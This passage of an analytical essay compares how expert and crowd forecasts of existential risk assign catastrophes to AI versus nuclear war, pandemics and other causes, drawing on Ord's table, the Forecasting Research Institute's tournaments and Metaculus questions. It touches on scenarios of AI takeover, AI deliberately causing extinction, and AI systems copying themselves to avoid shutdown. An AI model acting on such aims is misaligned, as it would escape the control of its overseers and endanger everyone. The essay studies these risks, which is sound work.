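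In the same talk, Ord discussed under pandemics the possibility that language models could teach people to make and release new pathogens. He said this would speed up the existing trend of biotechnology becoming available to more people, and would raise the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed those abilities from future systems. So by 2024 he was treating AI as a cause of pandemic risk, but he still counted that risk in the pandemic row.

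## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two years after Ord drew up his table alone, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, put similar questions to 169 people. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the two numbers, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters because 88 answered the AI questions.

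In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their forecasts. Next the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

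Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would predict, and the closest guesses earned the best scores. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question before anyone knows the answer, but it may also reward them for knowing their colleagues. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

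The organisers asked for a forecast of the risk from each main cause and a separate forecast of the total. A person's forecasts for the causes did not have to add up to their total. Ord's table has a row for unforeseen dangers, but in the tournament these can only appear as a gap between the sum of the causes' forecasts and the total.

### What each question counted

The tournament defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. An AI takeover that left at least 90% of people alive would count as neither. The extinction threshold is also very hard to meet. One team noted that uncontacted tribes alone are thought to number about ten thousand people, and others argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down remote villagers. That is a good argument against extinction,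 but it doesn't address whether AI would control the future.

For nuclear weapons, the organisers specified a but-for test. The weapons count as the cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the previous year. Deaths from both the blasts and nuclear winter count. To apply the test, forecasters could imagine the weapons unexpectedly failing. If the disaster would have been about as likely anyway, nuclear weapons do not count as the cause. Who launched them doesn't matter, so a nuclear war started by an AI system can count fully as nuclear risk.

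This is the but-for rule applied to nuclear weapons instead of AI, and it can give different answers from the instrument rule. Suppose a nuclear war wrecked the world's hospitals and a natural plague killed a tenth of humanity within months. The instrument rule would count those deaths under natural pandemics, but the tournament would count them as nuclear if the war had made the plague so deadly. The tournament would not count a disaster as nuclear if an AI system fired nuclear missiles but could easily have killed as many people by other means.

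For the AI question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The word "cause" again suggests the but-for rule, and the teams' written reasons show that at least some forecasters read the AI questions that broadly. One team's list of dangers from systems well short of general intelligence included the use of AI in war, with nuclear material and with pathogens. Another team expected overconfident militaries to bring AI into strategic planning without understanding it, which could lead to nuclear war. The takeover-only rule would exclude that scenario because no AI system escapes human control in it. Many forecasters on a third team were thinking of a super-pathogen that an AI develops or releases, by accident or on purpose.

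A one-year limit like the nuclear one would matter more for AI, since somebody could design a pathogen with AI's help and keep it in a freezer for three years.

The tournament asked separate questions about genetically engineered pathogens and all other pathogens. The category depended on the organism, which amounts to the instrument rule, so an engineered pathogen belonged in the first category whether a cult, a government or an AI system made it. Williams, who wrote up the biological results, points to a possible gap in the tournament's narrower questions on biological weapons, which covered use by states and by non-state actors. An AI that releases a pathogen by itself may be neither.

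The question on total risk covered disasters from any source and counted each one only once. But a single disaster could count under two of the questions on specific causes. An AI-designed plague would count under both AI and engineered pathogens, and a nuclear war set off by AI under both AI and nuclear weapons. Adding the answers would therefore double-count such disasters. The organisers avoided this problem for natural plagues. Vasco Grilo notes in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that the question on non-human causes, such as asteroids, explicitly excluded pathogens.

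The organisers also collected the pathogen forecasts differently. The institute's funders worried that an open discussion of how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce dangerous information, so the organisers asked these questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament, with no written reasons. Fourteen biological-risk experts completed the early survey, but only seven completed the later one, which supplied the published figures. The pathogen figures are therefore quick answers, while the other forecasts followed months of argument. Nobody recorded whether they had already counted AI-made pathogens under AI, so some people may have left them out of their survey answers and others may have counted them twice.

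### Median forecasts for 2100

The expert figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens come from specialists in each field, but the expert figure for total risk comes from experts of every kind.

| Cause | Global catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
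| Other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Sum of the four rows | 7.98% | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |
| AI's share of the sum | 27% | 81% | 66% |
| AI's share of the separate total | 24% | 38% | 50% |

AI's share of extinction risk in the superforecasters' answers is either 81% or 38%, depending on the denominator. That choice matters far more here than in Ord's table, where it moved AI's share between 53% and 60%.

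Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI extinction about five times as likely as nuclear extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts implies that roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones and just over 1% of those from engineered pathogens. Participants doubted that nuclear war could reach the Southern Hemisphere's more remote islands or the Arctic. They considered an AI that meant to kill everyone a more serious threat, presumably because it could keep trying.

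AI's share also grows with the length of the forecast. Measured against the separate total, AI accounts for 1% of the superforecasters' extinction risk by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 38% by 2100. They evidently expected dangerous AI to arrive later in the century, if at all.

The experts' 50% is harder to interpret because the 3% comes from AI specialists and the 6% from all the experts. Specialists may give the danger they study a higher probability than other experts do. The 13 nuclear specialists put nuclear extinction at 0.55%, while experts from unrelated fields put it at 0.19%. If AI specialists differ from their colleagues in the same way, 3% is too high to use as a share of the 6%. The figures for global catastrophe fit together even less well. AI specialists gave AI 12% and nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 8%, which together equal the experts' 20% total for all causes, including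 pandemics.

The totals are easy to confuse with the AI figures. At one point in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives the forecasts of AI extinction as 6% and 1%, which are the totals for all causes. Elsewhere in the interview he gives the correct figures, 3% and 0.38%. The mistaken figures would imply that the forecasters attributed all extinction risk to AI.

A similar mix-up may affect a result that Hadshar highlights, that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of AI extinction when told to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. (The survey defined this as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation.) Among the 78 who answered the later survey, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%, and it became 1% on that assumption. But the survey asked for the probability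 of human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it. The whole group's forecast for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AI, was also 1%. Some of the apparent increase could therefore come from including nuclear war and other causes besides AI.

### Why the causes do not add up to the total

The superforecasters put total extinction risk at 1%, but the four rows add up to 0.53 percentage points less than that. For global catastrophe, the rows fall 1.07 points short of the 9.05% total. Double-counting can't explain either gap, because it would raise the sum of the rows.

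As with the 2008 survey, the medians for individual dangers need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster is consistent. If three people each give a different danger 1% and the other two dangers 0.1%, each person's total is 1.2%. But the median for each danger is 0.1%, so the medians sum to 0.3%, a quarter of that total. The sum can also be too high. If each person instead gives a different danger 0% and the other two 1%, the medians sum to 3%, although each person's total is 2%.

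This effect disappears if participants' forecasts fall in the same order for every danger, because the same person then gives the median forecast for each one. The tournament partly fit this pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who rated AI risk higher also tended to rate biological and nuclear risk higher. Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, whatever the threat. But the correlation was far from perfect, and forecasts of extinction varied so widely that even small differences in order could create a large gap between the medians.

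Grilo pooled the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, converted each forecast for 2100 into an annual risk, and left out the few that were exactly zero. For AI, the 95th percentile forecast was 489,000 times the 5th percentile forecast, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear weapons. Over the whole period to 2100, the AI forecasts were about 37% at the 95th percentile and about one in a million at the 5th.

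His figures also allow a better check on the gap, because if each person's causes sum to their total, the mean causes must sum to the mean total, which isn't true of medians. In the pooled data, the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and other non-human causes add up to only 50% of the median total, while the means add up to 90% of the mean total. The comparison is rough, since slightly different numbers of people answered each question. Most of the gap in the pooled forecasts therefore seems to come from using medians, and the same is probably true of the superforecasters' missing half. The remaining tenth must cover pathogens, which were not in the main tournament, and every danger the organisers did not ask about. If participants counted some disasters under both AI and nuclear weapons, the remainder is larger than a tenth.

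AI's share of extinction risk also depends on the type of average. It is 40% by the geometric mean (*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*), 45% by the median and 73% by the arithmetic mean. A few very worried participants dominate the arithmetic mean, and they worry mostly about AI. At the 95th percentile, the annual risk from AI is about 11 times the risk from nuclear weapons, but at the 5th percentile the nuclear risk is about 7 times the AI risk. The most and least worried participants therefore seem to disagree about which risk is larger, so a single AI share for the whole group describes neither well.

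Some risk probably lies outside the named causes. The organisers did not ask about climate catastrophe because experts told them that the damage would come too slowly to kill 10% of humanity in five years and was extremely unlikely to cause extinction. They also did not ask about nanotechnology, non-nuclear war or technologies nobody has thought of. The nuclear question left out power-plant accidents and dirty bombs, although the Forecasting Research Institute says its experts did not think the omitted nuclear risks could plausibly be catastrophic.

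People may also have estimated the total carelessly. The superforecasters' totals for extinction were all round numbers: 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. For 2050, the AI, nuclear and other non-human medians add up to 0.04%, which leaves about 86% of the total unexplained. Pathogens can't explain the gap, since the superforecasters gave them only 0.012% by 2100. Karger acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

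### How much the counting rule could change AI's share

The tournament had no question about how much each cause overlapped with AI, but the medians set rough limits if they are treated as one person's forecast. For extinction, the superforecasters gave AI 0.38%, nuclear weapons 0.074% and engineered pathogens 0.01%, out of a total of 1%. Both limits assume that AI would be involved in every nuclear or pathogen disaster. If the forecasters also counted those disasters under AI, the instrument rule would remove 0.084 percentage points from AI's figure and lower its share of the total from 38% to 30%. If they read the AI question narrowly and left those disasters out, the but-for rule would add 0.084 points and raise the share to 46%.

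For global catastrophe, the same calculation barely narrows AI's share. Forecasters gave nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens a combined 4.8%, more than twice AI's 2.13%. If every AI catastrophe were a nuclear war or pandemic that forecasters had counted twice, AI's share under the instrument rule would be zero. If every nuclear and engineered-pathogen catastrophe depended on AI and was missing from AI's row, its but-for share would be 77%. Both extremes are implausible, but the published medians don't rule them out. The extinction share is less sensitive to the choice of rule because these forecasters thought nuclear weapons and pathogens very unlikely to kill everyone. It could still change much more if AI is behind some of the 0.53 percentage points outside the four rows.

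### How participants would divide money and researchers

In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to divide resources among the risks. One question was about an extra $10,000, and another was about the time of 100 new researchers. A third was about $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on avoiding catastrophe. Each answer divides a fixed amount, so the shares add up to 100%, unlike the participants' probabilities for the risks.

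Both groups gave AI the largest allocation on all three questions in both surveys, with one exception. In the later survey, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI was underfunded at the margin. That seems plausible, because someone who expects nuclear weapons to cause most catastrophes could still give the next $10,000 to AI if governments already pay for arms control and almost nobody pays for work on AI risk. The allocations show where people thought money would help, so they are not estimates of AI's share of the risk.

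### Later evidence on accuracy

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of being proved wrong soon. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The institute ran a smaller follow-up study of this disagreement in 2023.

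The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave much lower estimates of AI risk than their colleagues. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Good scorers also gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction generally, so their lower AI estimates don't show that AI's share of the total should be smaller. It is also unclear whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are better at predicting events eighty years away.

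The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests the forecasts more directly, by comparing them with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across that question and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

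These results do not settle which group to trust on long-range risk. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how large people thought the long-range risks were. Simple rules, such as assuming nothing would change or the current trend would continue, were at least as accurate as the typical participant.

The errors about AI affect how much of the total risk should be attributed to it. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of their arguments for low AI risk relied on doubts that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030, which now looks much too low; experts gave 9%. Superforecasters also attributed 10% of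 extinction risk by 2050 to AI, rising to 38% by 2100. If AI is developing decades faster than they expected, its share by 2050 should be closer to 38% than to 10%, although faster progress could also make AI safer in some ways, for instance if AI systems help with safety research, as some teams hoped.

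## Sceptics and worried experts forecast disasters that would not happen without AI

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of structured argument in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of them.

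The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also met on video calls that paired a sceptic with a concerned participant, and each tried to summarise the other's view. They also forecast 37 nearer-term events, such as a war between major powers or evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and said how each event would change their forecast of catastrophe.

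Very few participants changed their minds. The sceptics' median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, many sceptics still thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the medians can't show how common either view is.

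### Which catastrophes count as caused by AI

The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning at least a million years with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. One sceptic worked out that an economy that small implied the deaths of at least 85% of the population. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would therefore not count, even if they never regained control. One concerned participant thought a takeover just as likely as before, but cut their forecast of AI risk from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to this kind of takeover, which they now put at 10%.

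The rule for deciding what AI "causes" is in the study's first appendix, in the resolution details for the main question, so it governs the headline medians of 0.12% and 20%. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe that the catastrophe "would not have occurred without post-2022 developments of AI technology". Half the panel would work on global health and half on long-run risks to humanity. (If humanity were extinct there would be no panel, so forecasters had to imagine the vote.)

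This is the but-for rule with a starting date. It compares the actual world with one in which AI stays as it was at the end of 2022, so a pathogen that someone could have designed with 2021 software doesn't count, even if its makers used newer AI. The date partly answers Levine's objection that a but-for share depends on how broadly the exposure is defined. But forecasters then have to imagine nearly eight decades in which AI never improves. The forecasts are also gross, meaning that they don't subtract the catastrophes AI prevents, because a panel can only judge catastrophes that happen.

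A vote works well when the answer is clear, as with an AI system that kills everyone on its own initiative, but badly when AI only makes a disaster more likely. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century is 1.2% without further AI progress and 2% with it, so that AI adds 0.8 percentage points. After such a war, a panel that knows only these odds would put the chance that AI was necessary at 40%. If its members vote yes only when they think that more likely than not, none of the 2 points counts as AI risk. If the risk without AI progress were 0.4%, AI would add 1.6 points, but the panel would be 80% confident every time and all 2 points would count. A forecaster who follows the wording literally will therefore understate AI's contribution when it is modest and overstate it when it is large.

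The organisers gave examples of how the rule applies to one of the nearer-term questions, on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030. Attacks by AI drones in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI. A terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous than anything the terrorist could otherwise have obtained. Harm that AI caused autonomously would also count. This question uses the same 80% vote and 2022 baseline as the main question, so the examples are the best guide to what the organisers meant in the main question.

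*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from a related project by the institute, used different wording. It defined the disaster as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as "a proximate cause". In law, a proximate cause is usually one closely enough connected to the harm for a court to assign responsibility, and many but-for causes are too remote to qualify. An AI system that releases a virus would be both kinds of cause. An AI boom that makes one country richer, alarms its rival and leads to nuclear war twenty years later might be a but-for cause of the war, but probably not a proximate one. The experts in that project gave an average of 17%, against a mean of 23.8% for the concerned group. The difference can't be attributed to the wording, because the participants and the definitions of disaster also differed.

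### Blake's reading

One of the sceptics, whom Rosenberg and colleagues give the pseudonym Blake, called the wording of the attribution rule "critical" in a forum post of 18 April 2023. Blake thought the rule would probably cover both a lethal new virus that bad actors created using AI and a nuclear war that happened because AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widespread over the following 77 years that it was hard to think of a sufficiently deadly disaster, other than an asteroid strike, that would not involve AI in a major way.

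Blake was explaining a forecast of 1.5% for a different question, whether AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within five years. The forecast for existential catastrophe was only 0.2%. Both questions used the same attribution wording, but many more of the disasters Blake had in mind could reach the lower death toll. Blake thought people were more likely to use AI to kill many others than to kill everyone. Ike, another sceptic, thought an all-out nuclear war with current stockpiles would very probably kill 60% of people but was unlikely to kill 99.99%.

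The group medians show the same difference. Sceptics gave AI a 1% chance of killing 60% of humanity, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group gave 32%, only 1.6 times theirs. The attribution rule doesn't explain the whole difference, because the sceptics gave other reasons too, including the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. But under that rule their 1% can include wars and pandemics that people start, and some sceptics clearly had such disasters in mind. Hank imagined an AI-designed weapon that destroys electronics, or a genetic change to rice that goes wrong, and noted that neither needs a malevolent AI.

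If Blake is right, a forecast of AI-caused disaster is nearly a forecast of disaster from all causes. That is believable for the 1.5% forecast, which is between the median superforecaster's totals for extinction (1%) and global catastrophe (about 9%) in the 2022 tournament. It is less believable for the 0.2% forecast, which is well below the same group's total for extinction alone, although the organisers chose sceptics for their low forecasts. The study had no question on total risk, so there is no way to check how much of it Blake attributed to other causes.

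Other sceptics seem to have thought mainly about AI systems with dangerous aims. Flint wrote that if very capable AI led to extinction, it would be because of major misalignment, meaning that the AI's goals differed greatly from what people wanted. Gus thought that extinction risk depended on AI becoming sentient, or at least independent. Both may have counted human misuse of AI as AI risk but thought it unlikely to kill everyone. Still, the sceptics' median probably combines forecasts from people who considered every disaster that AI makes possible with forecasts from people who considered only takeover.

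### Whether a but-for rule absorbs everything

Blake concludes that nearly every catastrophe would *involve* AI, but that isn't enough to satisfy the rule, which requires that the catastrophe would not have happened without newer AI. By 2080 a general may well plan a war with AI, just as today's generals plan with computers, but the war might have started anyway.

If AI improves for decades, it will change who governs, which countries are rich and which weapons exist. A given nuclear war in 2080 would almost certainly not have happened if AI had stopped improving in 2022, because the leaders who fought it and the crisis that caused it would not have existed. If "the catastrophe" in the rule means that exact war, then almost every human-made disaster late in the century counts as AI risk, and by the same argument as electricity risk.

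The alternative is to ask whether a *similar* catastrophe would have happened. The organisers took this view in their note about Ukraine, which they added three weeks after Blake's post. It makes a large difference. Suppose the risk from human-made pandemics this century is 2% whether or not AI improves, but every laboratory in the world with better AI uses it. Under the exact-event reading, AI gets all 2 points and its share of pandemic risk is 100%. Under the similar-event reading it gets none, which seems right, because stopping AI in 2022 would have made nobody safer. (The first reading comes close to counting epidemiologists' etiologic cases, and the second to counting excess cases.)

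Blake's example of a virus made by a small group still counts as AI risk if the group could not have made the virus without AI and had no other way to do comparable harm. The nuclear war example is much more doubtful, because countries have come close to nuclear war without AI, and a panel might conclude that some such war could have happened anyway.

So a but-for rule still makes sense in a world full of AI, provided that it compares similar disasters rather than identical ones. The comparison is hard to make, because a forecaster needs one estimate of the risk with AI progress and another without it, and the study's participants gave only a single number. The further ahead they looked, the less they could know about the world without AI, and the easier it would have been to assume, as Blake did, that AI would cause whatever went wrong.

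A narrower cause would be easier to assess. For example, forecasters could estimate the effect of a perfect filter on pathogen design without having to construct an alternative history of the whole century. But they would need separate estimates for AI's effects on wealth, politics and war, and those estimates would overlap.

### Misuse, intent and accident

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers added a survey that divided possible futures up to 2100 into 11 outcomes, which were meant to be mutually exclusive. AI leads to extinction in three of them.

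| How extinction happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Concerned ÷ sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| Powerful AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| Powerful AI causes it without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Sum of the medians | 15.5% | 0.06% | |

The unintended cases include simultaneous failures of critical infrastructure, and profit-seeking AI systems that release enough carbon dioxide to make most of the Earth uninhabitable. "Powerful" AI means AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

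Misuse makes up 0.5 of the concerned group's 15.5 points, or about 3%, and 0.03 of the sceptics' 0.06, or half. An estimator who followed the takeover-only rule, and so filed misuse under pandemics or war, would hardly change the concerned group's AI risk but would halve the sceptics'. This would also widen the gap between the groups, raising the concerned group's sum from roughly 290 times the sceptics' to 600 times.

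Those ratios use more precise sceptic medians than the table shows. The numbers are so small that, with the table's rounded figures, the sceptics' misuse share could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. But Rosenberg and colleagues published the unrounded ratios between the groups, which imply sceptic medians of about 0.028%, 0.015% and 0.010%, and therefore a misuse share of 53%.

A larger uncertainty is that the medians for separate outcomes need not add up to the median for all of them together. Survey participants estimated the chance that any of six bad outcomes would happen by 2100: the three kinds of extinction, a halving of the population, and very low well-being caused either by misuse or by AI itself. The sceptics' six separate medians sum to 7.55%, almost exactly their median of 7.6% for the whole set. The concerned group's six medians sum to 23.5%, but their median for the whole set was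 35%.

Even if misuse were three times as likely as the concerned group's median forecast and the other two figures stayed the same, it would make up only 9% of their extinction risk. The sceptics' share is much less certain, because it compares tiny probabilities from at most 11 people, whose forecasts for existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. It is reasonable to conclude that misuse makes up far more of the sceptics' estimate than of the concerned group's, but not that it makes up exactly half.

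The survey also covers less than the main question. If people exterminated humanity with a virus designed by an AI that fell short of the "powerful" threshold, that would count under the main question but not under any of the three extinction outcomes. It would presumably go under "other", to which the sceptics gave 1% and the concerned group 4%. Blake's nuclear war is also hard to place. The people who start it mean to fight a war but perhaps not to end humanity, so it might belong with the unintended cases. The scenario described by Quentin, in the concerned group, is hard to place because states first misuse AI and then lose control of it.

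All the survey's figures assume that nothing other than AI causes extinction first, which raises them slightly. If someone thought other causes had a 5% chance of ending humanity, a 12% answer would correspond to 11.4% without that assumption. The probabilities of the three kinds of AI extinction would shrink in the same proportion, so the misuse share would stay the same, but calculating AI's share of total risk would require the correction. The assumption also brings back the problem of attribution, because a participant who thought of an AI-designed plague as a biological disaster might have left it out altogether, although the survey's example of misuse was people developing extremely dangerous weapons.

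The two groups' views of the future help explain why they weigh misuse so differently. Both thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with median forecasts of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many sceptics expected AI to remain a tool for most of that time, so its dangers would come mainly from how people use it.

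The nearer-term forecasts fit this explanation. One of the questions that mattered most to the sceptics was whether leading superforecasters in 2030 would be at least 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The question was not about AI, yet the median sceptic put AI catastrophe at 0.75% if the answer was yes and 0.19% if it was no, while the median concerned participant gave 25% either way. Under the but-for rule, a deadly new weapon adds to AI risk if nobody could have built or used it without AI, which may explain the difference between the sceptics' two forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another reason, which may also apply: many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone quickly, and such a weapon would remove part of that doubt.

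Misuse makes up more of the risk in both groups' forecasts when the disaster is oppression rather than extinction. The survey included futures in which humanity does not go extinct but typical well-being falls below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group gave a 2% chance that people would bring about such a future by using AI to do great harm, for instance through a global surveillance state, and a 1% chance that AI would cause one without human direction. The sceptics gave 4% and 2.5%. Misuse is about two-thirds of this risk for the concerned group and three-fifths for the sceptics. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes such a future, but Ord's broader definition would include it if it were permanent. If even one in a hundred of the misuse futures in the sceptics' forecast were permanent, they would add about 0.04 percentage points of existential risk, more than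 all the misuse in their extinction forecast.

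## Metaculus's catastrophe questions and a model built on them

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probability forecasts, has a question on how likely AI is to be the cause if a global catastrophe happens by 2100. The median answer was 46% in May 2023 and 25% by June 2026. A 2023 essay used the 46% figure to estimate how much existential risk comes from loss of control over AI and how much comes from AI making wars, pandemics and other disasters worse. The two estimates were almost equal, so counting those disasters under their own categories instead of as AI risk cuts the essay's figure for AI roughly in half.

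### How the questions fit together

The question belongs to the Ragnarök series. A Metaculus user, Tamay (2018), opened the series by asking whether the world's population will fall by a tenth or more within some five-year period before 2100. Further questions assume that this happens and ask whether the cause will be AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, a natural pandemic, or something else. A last group assumes a catastrophe with a particular cause and asks whether the population will fall by 95% or more. In its summary of the series, Metaculus multiplies the answers together:

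P(95% fall due to AI) = P(10% fall) × P(due to AI, given a 10% fall) × P(95% fall, given an AI catastrophe)

The table compares the May 2023 forecasts with the latest ones. The 25% is the June 2026 figure from Metaculus's *Ragnarök Question Series*, and the 35% and 30% date from October 2025.

| Question | May 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, before 2100? | 38% | 35% |
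| If so, will it be due to AI? | 46% | 25% |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, will the fall reach 95%? | 68% | 30% |
| All three together | 11.9% | 2.6% |

Metaculus forecasters think a catastrophe is about as likely as they did in 2023, but the implied chance that AI kills 95% of humanity has dropped by more than three-quarters. The estimated chance that AI would be the cause of a catastrophe fell fairly steadily, from 35% in September 2024 to 30% the following March. The estimated chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity changed much more erratically. It was still 65% in September 2024, but was 45% in December and 22% in August 2025. It's hard to think of anything in the last months of 2024 that made an AI catastrophe so much more survivable, so the change may largely reflect who was forecasting.

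The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagree. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, reports that when the median for AI as the cause was 40%, the middle half of individual answers ran from 15% to 75%.

Other Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Ragnarök series. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (2025) points out that Metaculus users gave human extinction before 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök answers implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population. Such a fall would leave about 400 million people alive, but both figures can be right only if humanity would survive it about 39 times in 40. Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good track records, implied 3.66% for the 95% fall. Averaging the same people's answers differently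 therefore changed the estimated risk by a factor of about three.

### Disasters with two causes

Each cause has its own question, so the answers need not add up to 100%. The next table combines the latest AI figures with 2025 forecasts, including those from Metaculus's questions on nuclear war and biotechnology and Tamay's 2021 question on "other risks". The last two columns multiply these figures by the 35% chance of a catastrophe.

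| Cause | Due to this cause, given a catastrophe | 95% fall, given this cause | Implied chance of a catastrophe | Implied chance of a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | no figure | 3.2% | no figure |
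| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | 49% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Sum | 112% | | 39.2% | 5.8% |

The causes add up to 112%. Some of the excess could be double-counting, for instance if forecasters counted an AI-designed pathogen under both AI and biotechnology. If one careful forecaster had given all seven answers and expected at most one catastrophe, the extra 12 points would have to come from disasters with more than one cause. Even if AI were one of two causes in all of those disasters, assigning them all to the other cause would lower AI's share only to 13%.

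But the sum can also exceed 100% without any shared causes, because two separate catastrophes can happen in one century. If the seven dangers were independent, as Metaculus assumes when it calculates a total, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 33%. The separate chances add up to 39%, which is 117% of that. Different people also answered each question, with 468 forecasting on AI and only 33 on "other risks". So we can infer very little from the 112% about how anyone treated a disaster with two causes.

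AI's share is larger for the worst disasters. It makes up 46% of the summed risk of a 95% fall in population, although this sum leaves out natural pandemics. Metaculus also asks whether a global catastrophe of any kind, if one occurred, would cause a fall that large, and in 2025 forecasters put the chance at 10%. That implies a total risk of 3.5%, well below the sum, and AI's 2.6 percentage points would be 75% of that total.

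The wording of the AI question is a better guide to what it covers. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, it asks about a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". "Principally" suggests that AI must be the main cause. That is stricter than the but-for rule and should usually leave each disaster in one category, but it is less clear which one. If a cult has an AI system design a virus, a forecaster could reasonably call either AI or biotechnology the main cause. The question's title refers to an AI "failure-mode", which seems to exclude a system that did exactly what the cult wanted, although "deployment" would include it.

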